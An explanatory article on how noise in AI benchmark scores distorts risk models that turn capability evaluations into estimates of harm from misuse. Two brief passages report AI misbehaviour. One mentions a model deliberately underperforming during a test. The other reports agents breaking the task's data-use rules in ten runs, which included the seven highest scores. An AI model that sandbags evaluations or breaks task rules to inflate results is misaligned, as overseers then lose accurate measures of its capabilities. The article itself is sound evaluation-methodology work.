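# Measurement error in AI evaluation scores and its effect on estimates of harm

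## How evaluation scores enter estimates of harm

Measurement error in AI evaluation is the difference between a model's test score and the ability the test was meant to measure. Part of this error is chance, since the same model could get a different score with other questions, a reworded prompt or a second attempt. Chance matters more when someone uses the scores to estimate how much harm AI models could help people do, because the error carries over into the estimate, often in ways that are hard to see from the scores alone.

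### Capability evaluations and risk models

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks under fixed settings and record how well it does. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, has 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the solver typically has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Some evaluations consist of one long task instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack a simulated computer network and counts how often they take it over. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest network, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Official evaluators sometimes publish the uncertainty in their scores. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi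 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, charts how often each model turned a known software flaw into a working attack, with a 95% confidence interval around each rate.

None of these numbers is an amount of harm. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs a risk model, which Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, describe as an organized explanation of the path from a capability to harm, together with a judgment of the harm's size or probability. A quantitative risk model puts a number on each part of the account. In the scheme of Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a misuse scenario has four kinds of parts: the number of actors who would try the attack (N), the attempts each makes in a year (A), the chance that each step of the attack succeeds given that the earlier ones did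 (p), and the damage from a successful attack (D). If every step has to succeed, then

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times A \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times D$$

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose 20 criminal groups each launch 5 attacks a year, an attack has three steps with success chances of 50%, 25% and 40%, and a successful attack costs the victim 2 million dollars. Of the 100 attacks, 5% succeed, so the expected harm is 10 million dollars a year. Now suppose that an AI model raises the chance of the second step from 25% to 30%. Then 6% of attacks succeed and the expected harm is 12 million. The step's chance went up by a fifth and so did the harm, which means that a mistake about the one becomes a mistake of the same proportion about the other. (In practice, Murray and colleagues give each part a range of plausible values and simulate many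 combinations, but the multiplication is the same.)

### From a score to a harm parameter

A risk model represents the effect of AI as changes to these parts, but nobody can directly observe the changes a new AI model causes. Murray and colleagues note that incident reports are too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. The closest thing to a direct measurement is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. But a large uplift study can take months to plan, run and analyze, and new AI models keep arriving in the meantime. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this problem central to its case for forecasting. Benchmarks are quicker to run, and testers can use the same one on every new model.

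Analysts would like a function that converts a benchmark score into the value of a harm parameter. Without one, the scores are difficult to act on. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for capability, and as Halstead and Righetti point out, it is currently hard to tell whether a weak result means that a model is safe or a strong one means that it is too risky. With such a function, an evaluator could make the kind of claim Murray and colleagues have in mind, such as 90% confidence that a model scoring above a certain level implies more than a billion dollars of expected damage a year.

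There are two ways to get such a function. One is to fit it to data on several models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to regress measured uplift on benchmark scores across existing models, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and run human experiments only as spot checks or when a prediction crosses a threshold. There is very little data for this regression. Their list of public studies of harmful tasks has nine entries, only five of which include an uplift ratio (performance with AI divided by performance without it). The ratios range from 0.94, slightly worse with AI, to 2.5, and the tasks are as different as planning an attack and reconstructing a virus.

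Researchers have done better with outcomes that are easier to study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with chatbots built on 17 base models. Persuasion rose by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power behind the model, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, assigned more than 500 professionals to one of 13 models and found that each year of model progress cut the time they needed for a task by 8%. Neither study uses a test score as the predictor, so neither has a test's measurement error there. But Hackenburg and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of computing power for most of the commercial models. For the models that developers had fine-tuned in their own ways, the increase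 was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The researchers suspect that differences in fine-tuning obscured the effect of scale, but computing power was also only estimated for most of these models.

The other way is to ask experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, showed cybersecurity specialists five tasks from the Cybench benchmark in order of difficulty. For each task, they asked what chance a crime group would have of creating malware successfully if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. The baseline without AI was 25%. The experts' answers implied a 30–35% chance with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The study was a small pilot. Seven experts answered for every task, the researchers set aside the answers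 of two who had misread the question, and the two discussion groups disagreed. One group thought that skill at these tasks would be a real advantage for criminals with limited technical ability, while the other thought that actual malware work is too messy for isolated tasks to be a good guide to it. SaferAI, the organization behind the pilot, has since extended the approach to nine cyber risk models.

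Expert estimates can also depend on whether AI reaches a single threshold on a test. The median biosecurity expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and five times higher, at 1.5%, if AI matched the best team of virologists on a particular troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

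Noise enters the two routes at different points. When an analyst fits a line to scores, the data that determine the slope already contain noise. Experts instead give estimates for a hypothetical model whose abilities are described to them, so test noise enters only when an analyst looks up a real model's score on the finished curve.

### Score, true capability and error

The capability score, W, is the number that an evaluation reports for a model, such as the percentage of tasks solved. The model's true capability, X, is the score it would average over all the items, prompts and runs of interest. An item is one question or task, and a run is one attempt under fixed settings. The harm parameter, Y, is a quantity in a risk model that capability may change, such as the chance that an attack step succeeds. The analyst wants to know how Y changes with X but has only W, which equals X plus an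 error.

The standard measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units, here percentage points. Models differ in true capability, and that spread makes it possible to learn how harm depends on capability. This spread is easy to confuse with the spread that a single model's scores would have if evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times. The standard deviation of those repeated scores is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score.

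Random error varies between repetitions and averages out over enough of them, but systematic error remains. If a fault in the testing software lowers every model's score by 5 points, even a hundred repetitions will all be 5 points too low. A line fitted across those models keeps the same slope, because every point moves sideways by the same amount. An estimate from an expert's curve will be wrong, however, because the analyst reads the curve at the wrong score. If the error is larger for some models than for others, the fitted slope changes too. Vaccaro and colleagues mention one possible cause of such uneven error, a model deliberately underperforming during a test.

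The slope itself comes from regression. On a graph with scores along the horizontal axis and the harm parameter up the vertical one, each model is a point. Ordinary least-squares regression finds the straight line for which the squared vertical distances between points and line have the smallest sum. Its slope, the change in Y that goes with one extra point of score, is

$$b = \frac{\text{covariance of } W \text{ and } Y}{\text{variance of } W}$$

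where the covariance is the average product of a model's distance from the mean score and its distance from the mean of Y. It is positive when high scores go with high values of Y. Only vertical distances count in this procedure. The method treats each point's horizontal position as exact, and a benchmark score is not.

### True capability needs a stated target

The definition of X does not specify which items it covers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possibilities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those. Evaluators commonly report a single percentage without saying which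 they mean. The percentage may well be the same for both, but the uncertainty around it is different.

In a hypothetical test of 100 items, a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 items and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 50. If the model takes this same test repeatedly, its scores have a standard error of 3 points. If the evaluator instead draws 100 new items each time from a large pool with the same mix of easy and hard items, the standard error is 5 points, because the selection of items also varies. Item selection alone contributes a standard error of 4 points, and the variances add (9 + 16 = 25). Running the model many times on the same 100 items and averaging the scores shrinks the 3-point error towards zero but doesn't reduce the 4-point error.

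The same pattern appears in real data. Keller and colleagues analyzed 22 models on three benchmarks, and in the accompanying announcement, NIST's *New Report*, the intervals for generalized accuracy on a set of hard science questions are wider than those for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark as it stands while the evidence leaves open which would do better on similar questions in general. A common formula, which divides the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items, is valid for generalized accuracy and overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. In the invented test it would give 5 points, whichever of the two the evaluator had in mind. (The NIST team also recommends mixed models, a kind of regression that can make the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise.)

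Generalized accuracy is usually more relevant to questions about harm than accuracy on the benchmark's own items, since the systems that criminals attack are not on the benchmark. But it covers only items similar to those on the benchmark. The skeptical experts in the Cybench study doubted that real malware work resembles the puzzles, and drawing more puzzles from the same pool would not have resolved their doubts.

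### A constructed example

The effect of noise on a slope is easiest to see when the true slope is known. In practice it never is, so this example uses invented numbers. Twelve models each take a 40-task cyber benchmark once. X is a model's average score over all tasks of the same kind, and Y is its chance of succeeding at one attack step. The analyst knows Y exactly for every model, so the benchmark scores are the only source of uncertainty.

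| Quantity (all invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Models tested | 12 |
| Benchmark | 40 tasks, one run per model |
| Mean true capability | 50% |
| Standard deviation of true capability, all twelve models | 10 points |
| Standard deviation of true capability, frontier models only | 4 points |
| True slope | 0.5 percentage points of Y per point of X |

The frontier models are the most advanced of the twelve, and their capabilities are much closer together than those of the whole group. Among all twelve, an attacker using a model one standard deviation above the mean is 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than one using an average model. Among the frontier models, the difference is 2 percentage points. The true slope is the same in both groups, but the differences to detect are smaller among the frontier models, which take the same 40-task test as the other models.

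Suppose the step is the second one in the earlier risk model, with a 25% chance of success, and a new AI model is 10 points more capable than its predecessor. With the true slope, the chance of success rises to 30% and the expected harm to $12 million a year. An analyst who used half the true slope would estimate 27.5% and $11 million, missing half of the increase. But the analyst cannot observe X and must estimate the slope from twelve scores, each from a single run. What slope will the analyst find, and how will it affect the risk estimate?

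## Where the noise in a score comes from and how large it is

The slope that the analyst finds depends on how far the twelve scores lie from the models' true capabilities. For a model that solves half of all tasks of this kind, the calculation is short. Each result is either 1 (solved) or 0 (failed), and the variance of such a result is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. At 50% this is 0.25, or 2,500 in squared percentage points. Averaging over 40 tasks divides it by 40:

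$$\text{error variance} = \frac{2500}{40} = 62.5 \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{62.5} \approx 7.9 \text{ points}$$

A model with a true capability of 50% will score below 42% or above 58% more than a quarter of the time. The standard error is 7.7 points at a true capability of 40% or 60%, so the noise is about the same for most of the twelve models. Their true capabilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, only slightly more than the noise. Among the frontier models, the standard deviation of true capability is 4 points, about half the noise.

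This calculation assumes that only the tasks and the model's luck on them vary. It assumes that the wording of the prompt has no effect, that a program checks the captured flags, and that the testing software behaves the same way every time. Real evaluations rarely meet all these conditions, and the extra sources of noise can matter as much as the 7.9 points.

### Choice of items and chance in the answers

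As in the earlier 100-item test, the 7.9 points combine the luck of the task selection with the luck of a particular run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them with a standard result, the law of total variance. If $A(x,\varepsilon)$ is a model's result on question $x$ with random seed $\varepsilon$, then

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A]}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction variance}}$$

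Data variance reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and prediction variance reflects different answers to the same question. When every result is right or wrong, and the model has a chance $p_i$ of solving item $i$ and an average chance $\bar p$, the equation becomes

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The left side depends only on the average, so with one run per task the total noise is the same however it divides between the two parts. Suppose a model is certain to solve half of the tasks in the pool and certain to fail the rest. All 62.5 units of variance in the example would then be data variance, and running the same 40 tasks again would give the same score. If the model instead had an even chance of solving each task, all 62.5 would be prediction variance, and choosing different tasks would make no difference.

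The division matters once an evaluator can afford more runs. With $K$ runs on each of $N$ items,

$$\text{error variance} = \frac{\text{data variance}}{N} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{NK}$$

so extra runs reduce only the prediction part. Wang finds that the chances $p_i$ fit a U-shaped curve well (a Beta distribution with parameters $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$), with many questions that a model nearly always or nearly never solves and fewer in between. For a single model's score, this curve implies an equal split, or 31.25 units each in the example. Repeating the 40 tasks many times would then lower the standard error from 7.9 points to 5.6, and only new tasks could lower it further.

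An evaluator needs at least two answers per question to separate prediction noise from differences between questions. An average of a few answers still contains some prediction noise, which makes questions look more different from one another than they are. To correct for this, the evaluator subtracts the estimated prediction variance, divided by the number of answers per question ($K$), from the variance of the question averages. In a test with five answers per question, Wang's estimates without this correction were still about 70% off with 2,000 resampled questions.

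Wang applied the method to the difference between two models' scores, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. The same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so an easy set of questions raises both scores, and much of the data noise cancels in the difference. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. The prediction standard error was about twice the data standard error, so the prediction variance was about four times the data variance.

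SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix 500 real software issues. Its leaderboard data contain one answer per task, which is enough to estimate the total noise but not to separate its components. However, Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, and found that the data standard error was only about a sixth of the prediction standard error. Chance in the answers was therefore the larger component in both cases. These results are for comparisons, though, and none of the noise cancels in a single model's score.

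### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

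Even when a model always picks the most probable token, it often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The evaluator can't control who else is using the server. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the resulting shifts on several kinds of processor and found that probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved significantly. When the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift is enough to change which one the model picks.

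The token the model has just written then affects everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, on the same task, produced identical text for 93 tokens. The next token differed, and the text turned to searching for a piece of code in one run and to checking the source in the other. The first run then looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right location and solved the task.

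The total noise would be the same even if the model's answers were perfectly repeatable. If the model always gave the same answer to a task, each $p_i$ would be 0 or 1, and all the variance would be data variance. The 40-task score would be identical on every run, but its standard error as an estimate of general capability would still be 7.9 points. Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, follow this pattern. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

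Setting the temperature to zero can also change the capability being tested. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for coding, with a simple agent program. It solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0, but only 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero for repeatability would have understated what a user could get from the model by 11 percentage points.

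### Run-to-run noise in agent evaluations

An agent takes many steps on each task, so small differences between runs can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation most systematically. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, then ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, or 60,000 attempts in total. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation was no smaller at temperature zero than at the recommended temperatures, and was sometimes larger.

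From these figures we can estimate how much of the noise in one model's score comes from run-to-run variation. Qwen3-32B, with one of the agent programs, solved 23.9% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. At that accuracy, the formula $\bar p(1-\bar p)/N$ gives a total standard error of 1.9 points for 500 tasks, so run-to-run variation accounts for a little over half of the variance. For Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the share is about a quarter. Both shares are rough because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The standard deviations are small because the benchmark is large. On 40 tasks of the same kind, they would be 3.5 times as large, or about 5 and 4 points.

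Counting the tasks whose outcome changes between identical runs also gives an estimate of the noise. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, had two conditions that were identical until after the first attempt at each task, so any difference in first attempts had to be noise. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) had different first-attempt outcomes in the two conditions, even though the temperature was zero. If two runs are independent, they disagree on an item with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is twice that item's prediction variance. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the average prediction variance, here about 0.058 per task. A 40-task test with the same disagreement rate would have a run-to-run standard error of 3.8 points, close to the figure for Devstral-2.

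Other agents are less stable. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimization problems, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three identical runs, but only 14 of them all three times. In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on office software, one model earned 80% of the credit for a task in one run and 10% in another. Such variation on individual tasks need not make the overall score very noisy. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent was run five times, and half of 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. The agent's overall quality index, which combines several measures, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

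When an evaluation has only one task, noise can't average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then measured how well the finished program ranked a million unseen flights. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the averages of the six combinations differed by only 0.0095. When the researchers compared combinations using three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28–44% of the time.

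Their results also contain a kind of noise that the pass-or-fail formula leaves out. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules about which data it could use, and these runs included the seven highest scores. Excluding those ten runs lowers the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. A few such runs barely change the average of many, but an evaluator with only one run might get one of them.

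Some benchmarks now require repeated trials. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, requires at least five per task. Averaging five trials cuts the prediction variance to a fifth of its single-trial value. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator would need about 9 runs of each agent to reliably detect a real improvement of 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, and about 36 runs to detect an improvement of 1 point.

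### Prompt wording

In early studies, the form of the prompt appeared to be the largest source of error. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites this result along with more recent work. The 76 points are the widest gap between formats, so they are a poor guide to the usual effect. Romanou and colleagues (2026) instead measured shares of variance and attributed up to half of the variation in performance to changes that preserve a prompt's meaning.

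Messing's own estimates come from a mixed model, a regression that treats some influences as fixed choices and others as random draws from a larger population. It describes the score $S$ for item $i$, prompt wording $v$, temperature $h$, AI model $m$ and repetition $r$. In slightly different notation from Messing's, it is

$$S_{ivhmr} = \mu + I_i + P_v + T_h + M_m + (IP)_{iv} + (IT)_{ih} + (PT)_{vh} + (IM)_{im} + (PM)_{vm} + e_{ivhmr}$$

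Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the single letters stand for how much an item, a wording, a temperature or a model changes the score by itself. The pairs are interactions. For example, $(IP)$ is large if a new wording raises scores on some items and lowers them on others. The term $e$ contains everything else, including the difference between repeated answers. Items and wordings count as random because the evaluator could have used others, while temperature and model are deliberate choices.

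Once a pilot study has estimated the variance of each random term, the analyst can predict the noise in an average score before running the full evaluation. For one model at one temperature, with $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ repetitions of each combination,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{I}+\sigma^2_{IT}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{P}+\sigma^2_{PT}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IP}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{NVR}$$

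The wording term is divided only by $V$, so adding items does not shrink it. A source that contributes very little to the variance of a single answer can therefore still account for most of the error in a long test.

Messing's study of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shows this well. It used 200 items, five wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions with three models from 2024 and 2025. Prompt wording by itself accounted for just 0.5% of the variance of individual answers, and Messing concludes that prompt engineering is not the bottleneck. Yet for a benchmark with a single wording, the formula points the other way. Messing's rounded estimates for one tested model come to about 0.101 for items, 0.003 for wording (most of it because different models respond differently to the same change), 0.011 for the interaction of items and wording, and 0.028 for repeated answers.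 With 200 items and one answer to each,

$$\frac{0.101}{200} + \frac{0.003}{1} + \frac{0.011}{200} + \frac{0.028}{200} \approx 0.0037$$

which is a standard error of 6.1 points. An analyst who left out the wording term would get 2.6 points. That is 57% too small, the same shortfall that Messing reports for ordinary standard errors in this study. Ten times as many items would reduce the 2.6 points to 0.8 and leave the wording's own contribution at 5.5 points, whereas averaging over five wordings would reduce it to 2.4.

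These are rough figures, since they rest on five wordings and three models. They also overstate the uncertainty for some models. Messing's corrected standard error allows for the choice of tested model as well as the prompt, and wording had little effect on two of the three. The ordinary 95% intervals still contained a model's own average in 93% of the configurations. On the other hand, an AI model wrote the alternative wordings as paraphrases of one another, and people writing prompts independently would probably produce more varied ones, so Messing treats the estimates of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound. (Whether wording should count as error at all depends on the question that the score has to answer.)

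### AI judges

A program can check a captured flag or a multiple-choice answer. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another AI model as a judge, and different judges may grade the same answer differently. Messing measured this with AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. He took 36 requests, covering subjects such as self-harm and violent crime, and four models' responses to each. After dropping three refusals, he had 141 pairs of request and response. Three AI judges each classified every pair as safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures, producing 50,760 verdicts.

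Disagreement between judges about particular items was the largest component, at 44% of the variance. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Judges agreed on most responses, and nearly all the disagreement concerned a small group of borderline cases. According to the model, using one judge instead of three would more than double the variance of the overall safety rate, while using twice as many items would cut it by 39%.

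The three judges may have disagreed because they differed in ability, ranging from a small model to one that Messing classes as frontier. To check, Messing had nine judges grade 24 of the items. Disagreement about particular items made up 24% of the variance for the original three judges but 61% for a group of three more advanced models. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that better judges would agree more. The responses were the same throughout, so all of this noise comes from the grading. Variation in a tested model's responses from run to run would add to it.

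The 44% depends on the statistical scale. Messing's main analysis uses probabilities, where the step from 50% to 55% is as large as the step from 94% to 99%. The analysis can instead use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other. On that scale, the step from 94% to 99% is about nine times as large as the step from 50% to 55%. Since 94% of the verdicts were "safe", switching to log-odds magnifies the differences that matter here, and the judges' share rises from 44% to 87%.

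| Share of variance | Safety verdicts, probability scale | Safety verdicts, log-odds scale | MMLU answers, probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 22.1% | 7.2% | 49.6% |
| Differences between judges (or tested models, for MMLU) on particular items | 44.2% | 87.0% | 20.6% |
| Effect of wording on particular items | 4.0% | 2.8% | 7.6% |
| Repeated answers and other residual variation | 28.5% | 1.8% | 19.8% |
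| Everything else | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Judge disagreement is the largest component on both scales, but residual variation falls from 28.5% on one to 1.8% on the other. An evaluator deciding whether to run more repetitions could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two columns. The design formula predicts the error of an average on the probability scale, so it requires the shares from that scale. Messing warns that even those exact shares do not carry over to a test with a different rate of safe responses.

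### The software and hardware around an agent

An agent's score depends partly on the computer it runs on. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources, and the most generous gave a score 6 points higher than the tightest, as *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), extra capacity up to about three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, such as crashes unrelated to the quality of the agent's work. Beyond that point, agents solved tasks that they had been unable to solve before, so the extra resources changed what the test measured. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

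Scores also vary with the hardware and software used to run a model. Messing cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that such technical differences changed results by up to nine points at temperature zero. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure failures. The missing 23 could have changed the full score by at most 4.6 points, but that could be enough to change the order of two models a few points apart.

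The harness is the program between the model and the computer that decides what the model sees, which tools it can use and when to stop. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, so an evaluator who set a fixed token limit per task would probably see larger differences in scores.

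Faults in the tasks can have a bigger effect than any of these. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including underspecified automatic checks and overspecified instructions. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.96). Because the error was systematic, repeated runs on the faulty version would not have revealed it. An analyst who looked up an agent's score on an expert's harm curve could have used a score that was 12 points too low.

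## Which variation counts as error when the question is harm

The error variance of 62.5 in the constructed example describes how far one model's score is likely to be from its true capability. An analyst who fits a line through twelve models needs a different figure, because part of that error is the same for all twelve and doesn't affect the slope. Attackers can also exploit some of the variation by retrying after a failure or rewording a request, and that part belongs to the capability the score should measure. The right error variance depends on the harm question, so an analyst can't take it directly from a published error bar.

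### Error that all models share

All twelve models take the same 40 tasks. Suppose these tasks are unusually hard, and every model scores 6 points lower than it would on a typical set. On the analyst's graph, every model's dot and the fitted line move left by 6 points. The slope stays the same, but the line's intercept, its height at a score of zero, rises by 3 percentage points because the true slope is 0.5.

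A model's score therefore has three parts. For model $m$,

$$W_m = X_m + S + E_m$$

where $S$ is the error that all the models share and $E_m$ is the model's own error. Only $E_m$ weakens the slope. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, makes the same distinction in its formula for "relative" error, the kind that matters for comparing models. The formula leaves out the general difficulty of the items and keeps the tendency of particular models to do well or badly on particular items.

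The size of each part follows from a rule of thumb that Wang tested on many models and benchmarks. Take two models, A and B, that answer the same questions and have the same average chance of success, $p$. The variance of the difference between their results on a question is

$$\operatorname{Var}[A-B] = \operatorname{Var}[A] + \operatorname{Var}[B] - 2\operatorname{Cov}[A,B]$$

Each of the first two terms on the right is $p(1-p)$. Wang found that the left side is also close to $p(1-p)$, so the covariance must be about half of that. The covariance is the variance of the shared part, and subtracting it from a model's total variance leaves the model's own part:

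$$p(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)$$

For the twelve models and their 40 tasks, this gives

$$\text{model-specific error variance} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2500}{40} = 31.25 \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

This is the error that affects the slope. It is well below the 10-point spread of true capability among all twelve models, but larger than the 4-point spread among the frontier models.

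Wang explains the rule with a simple theory in which each question has its own chance of being solved. That chance is the same for any two models of equal average ability, and the chances across questions follow the U-shaped curve. The shared part then comes from which tasks were selected, and a model's own part comes from randomness in its answers. If the theory were exact, an evaluator could remove all 31.25 units by running the same tasks many times. But real models also differ in which tasks are hard for them, and repetition doesn't remove those differences. On MATH500, these differences made up about a fifth of the variance of the difference between two models' scores. The same share in the example would leave 6.25 units after many repetitions, a standard error of 2.5 points.

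Published error bars usually include both parts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. To get a confidence interval, METR recalculates the time horizon on many random resamples of its tasks, separately for each model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. But the models take largely the same tasks. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because the models' performance is correlated. If Wang's rule also held for time horizons, the standard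 error of a difference would be about 30% smaller than the separate intervals imply.

METR's data also contain an example of error specific to one model. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them usually changed a model's 50% time horizon by only 5–10%. But Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR traced almost all of this drop to a handful of machine learning tasks that the model did unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model is also strong on similar tasks elsewhere. A different choice of tasks would have changed this model's estimate much more than the other models' estimates.

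### When the shared error does not cancel

The reduction from 62.5 to 31.25 applies only if all the models were tested on the same items. If each model were tested on its own random set of 40 tasks, differences in task selection would add to the differences between models' scores, and all 62.5 units would count as error. A different problem arises if the older models were tested on one benchmark and the newer models on a harder replacement. The difference in difficulty then shifts one group of points relative to the other, and since newer models tend to be more capable, this changes the slope directly.

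The rule is also best supported for models of similar ability. Wang plotted only pairs whose scores were less than five standard errors apart, or about 11 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The strongest and weakest of the twelve invented models could easily be 30 points apart. A hard set of tasks probably lowers scores of 35% and 65% by similar amounts, but it can barely lower the score of a model that already fails nearly every task. When the shift depends on capability, it affects the slope as well as the intercept.

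Wang's data cover only tests with right and wrong answers, and the rule has exceptions even there. On a multiple-choice test where models score close to chance, for example, every question is about equally hard for a model that is guessing. Because there are no differences in difficulty to affect all the models alike, nearly all the error is specific to each model.

When models are compared on the same prompt, much of the effect of its wording does not cancel, because models respond differently to the same wording. *State of What Art* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, usually with many paraphrases of each instruction. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of one model by 28 percentage points and raised that of a larger version of the same model by 46. For 15 of 25 tasks, the paper found two wordings that ranked the models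 in largely opposite orders. These are extreme cases, since a task with 200 wordings has almost 20,000 pairs to choose from, and the models are now old. But *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had a similar result. It compared 58 prompts on six models, and for most pairs of models, how well a prompt worked for one was only weakly correlated with how well it worked for the other.

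An error bar is therefore too wide for the slope if it includes the error from task selection that all models share, and too narrow if it leaves out the effects of wording that differ between models. The 31.25 in the example does not account for wording, because the example assumes that wording has no effect.

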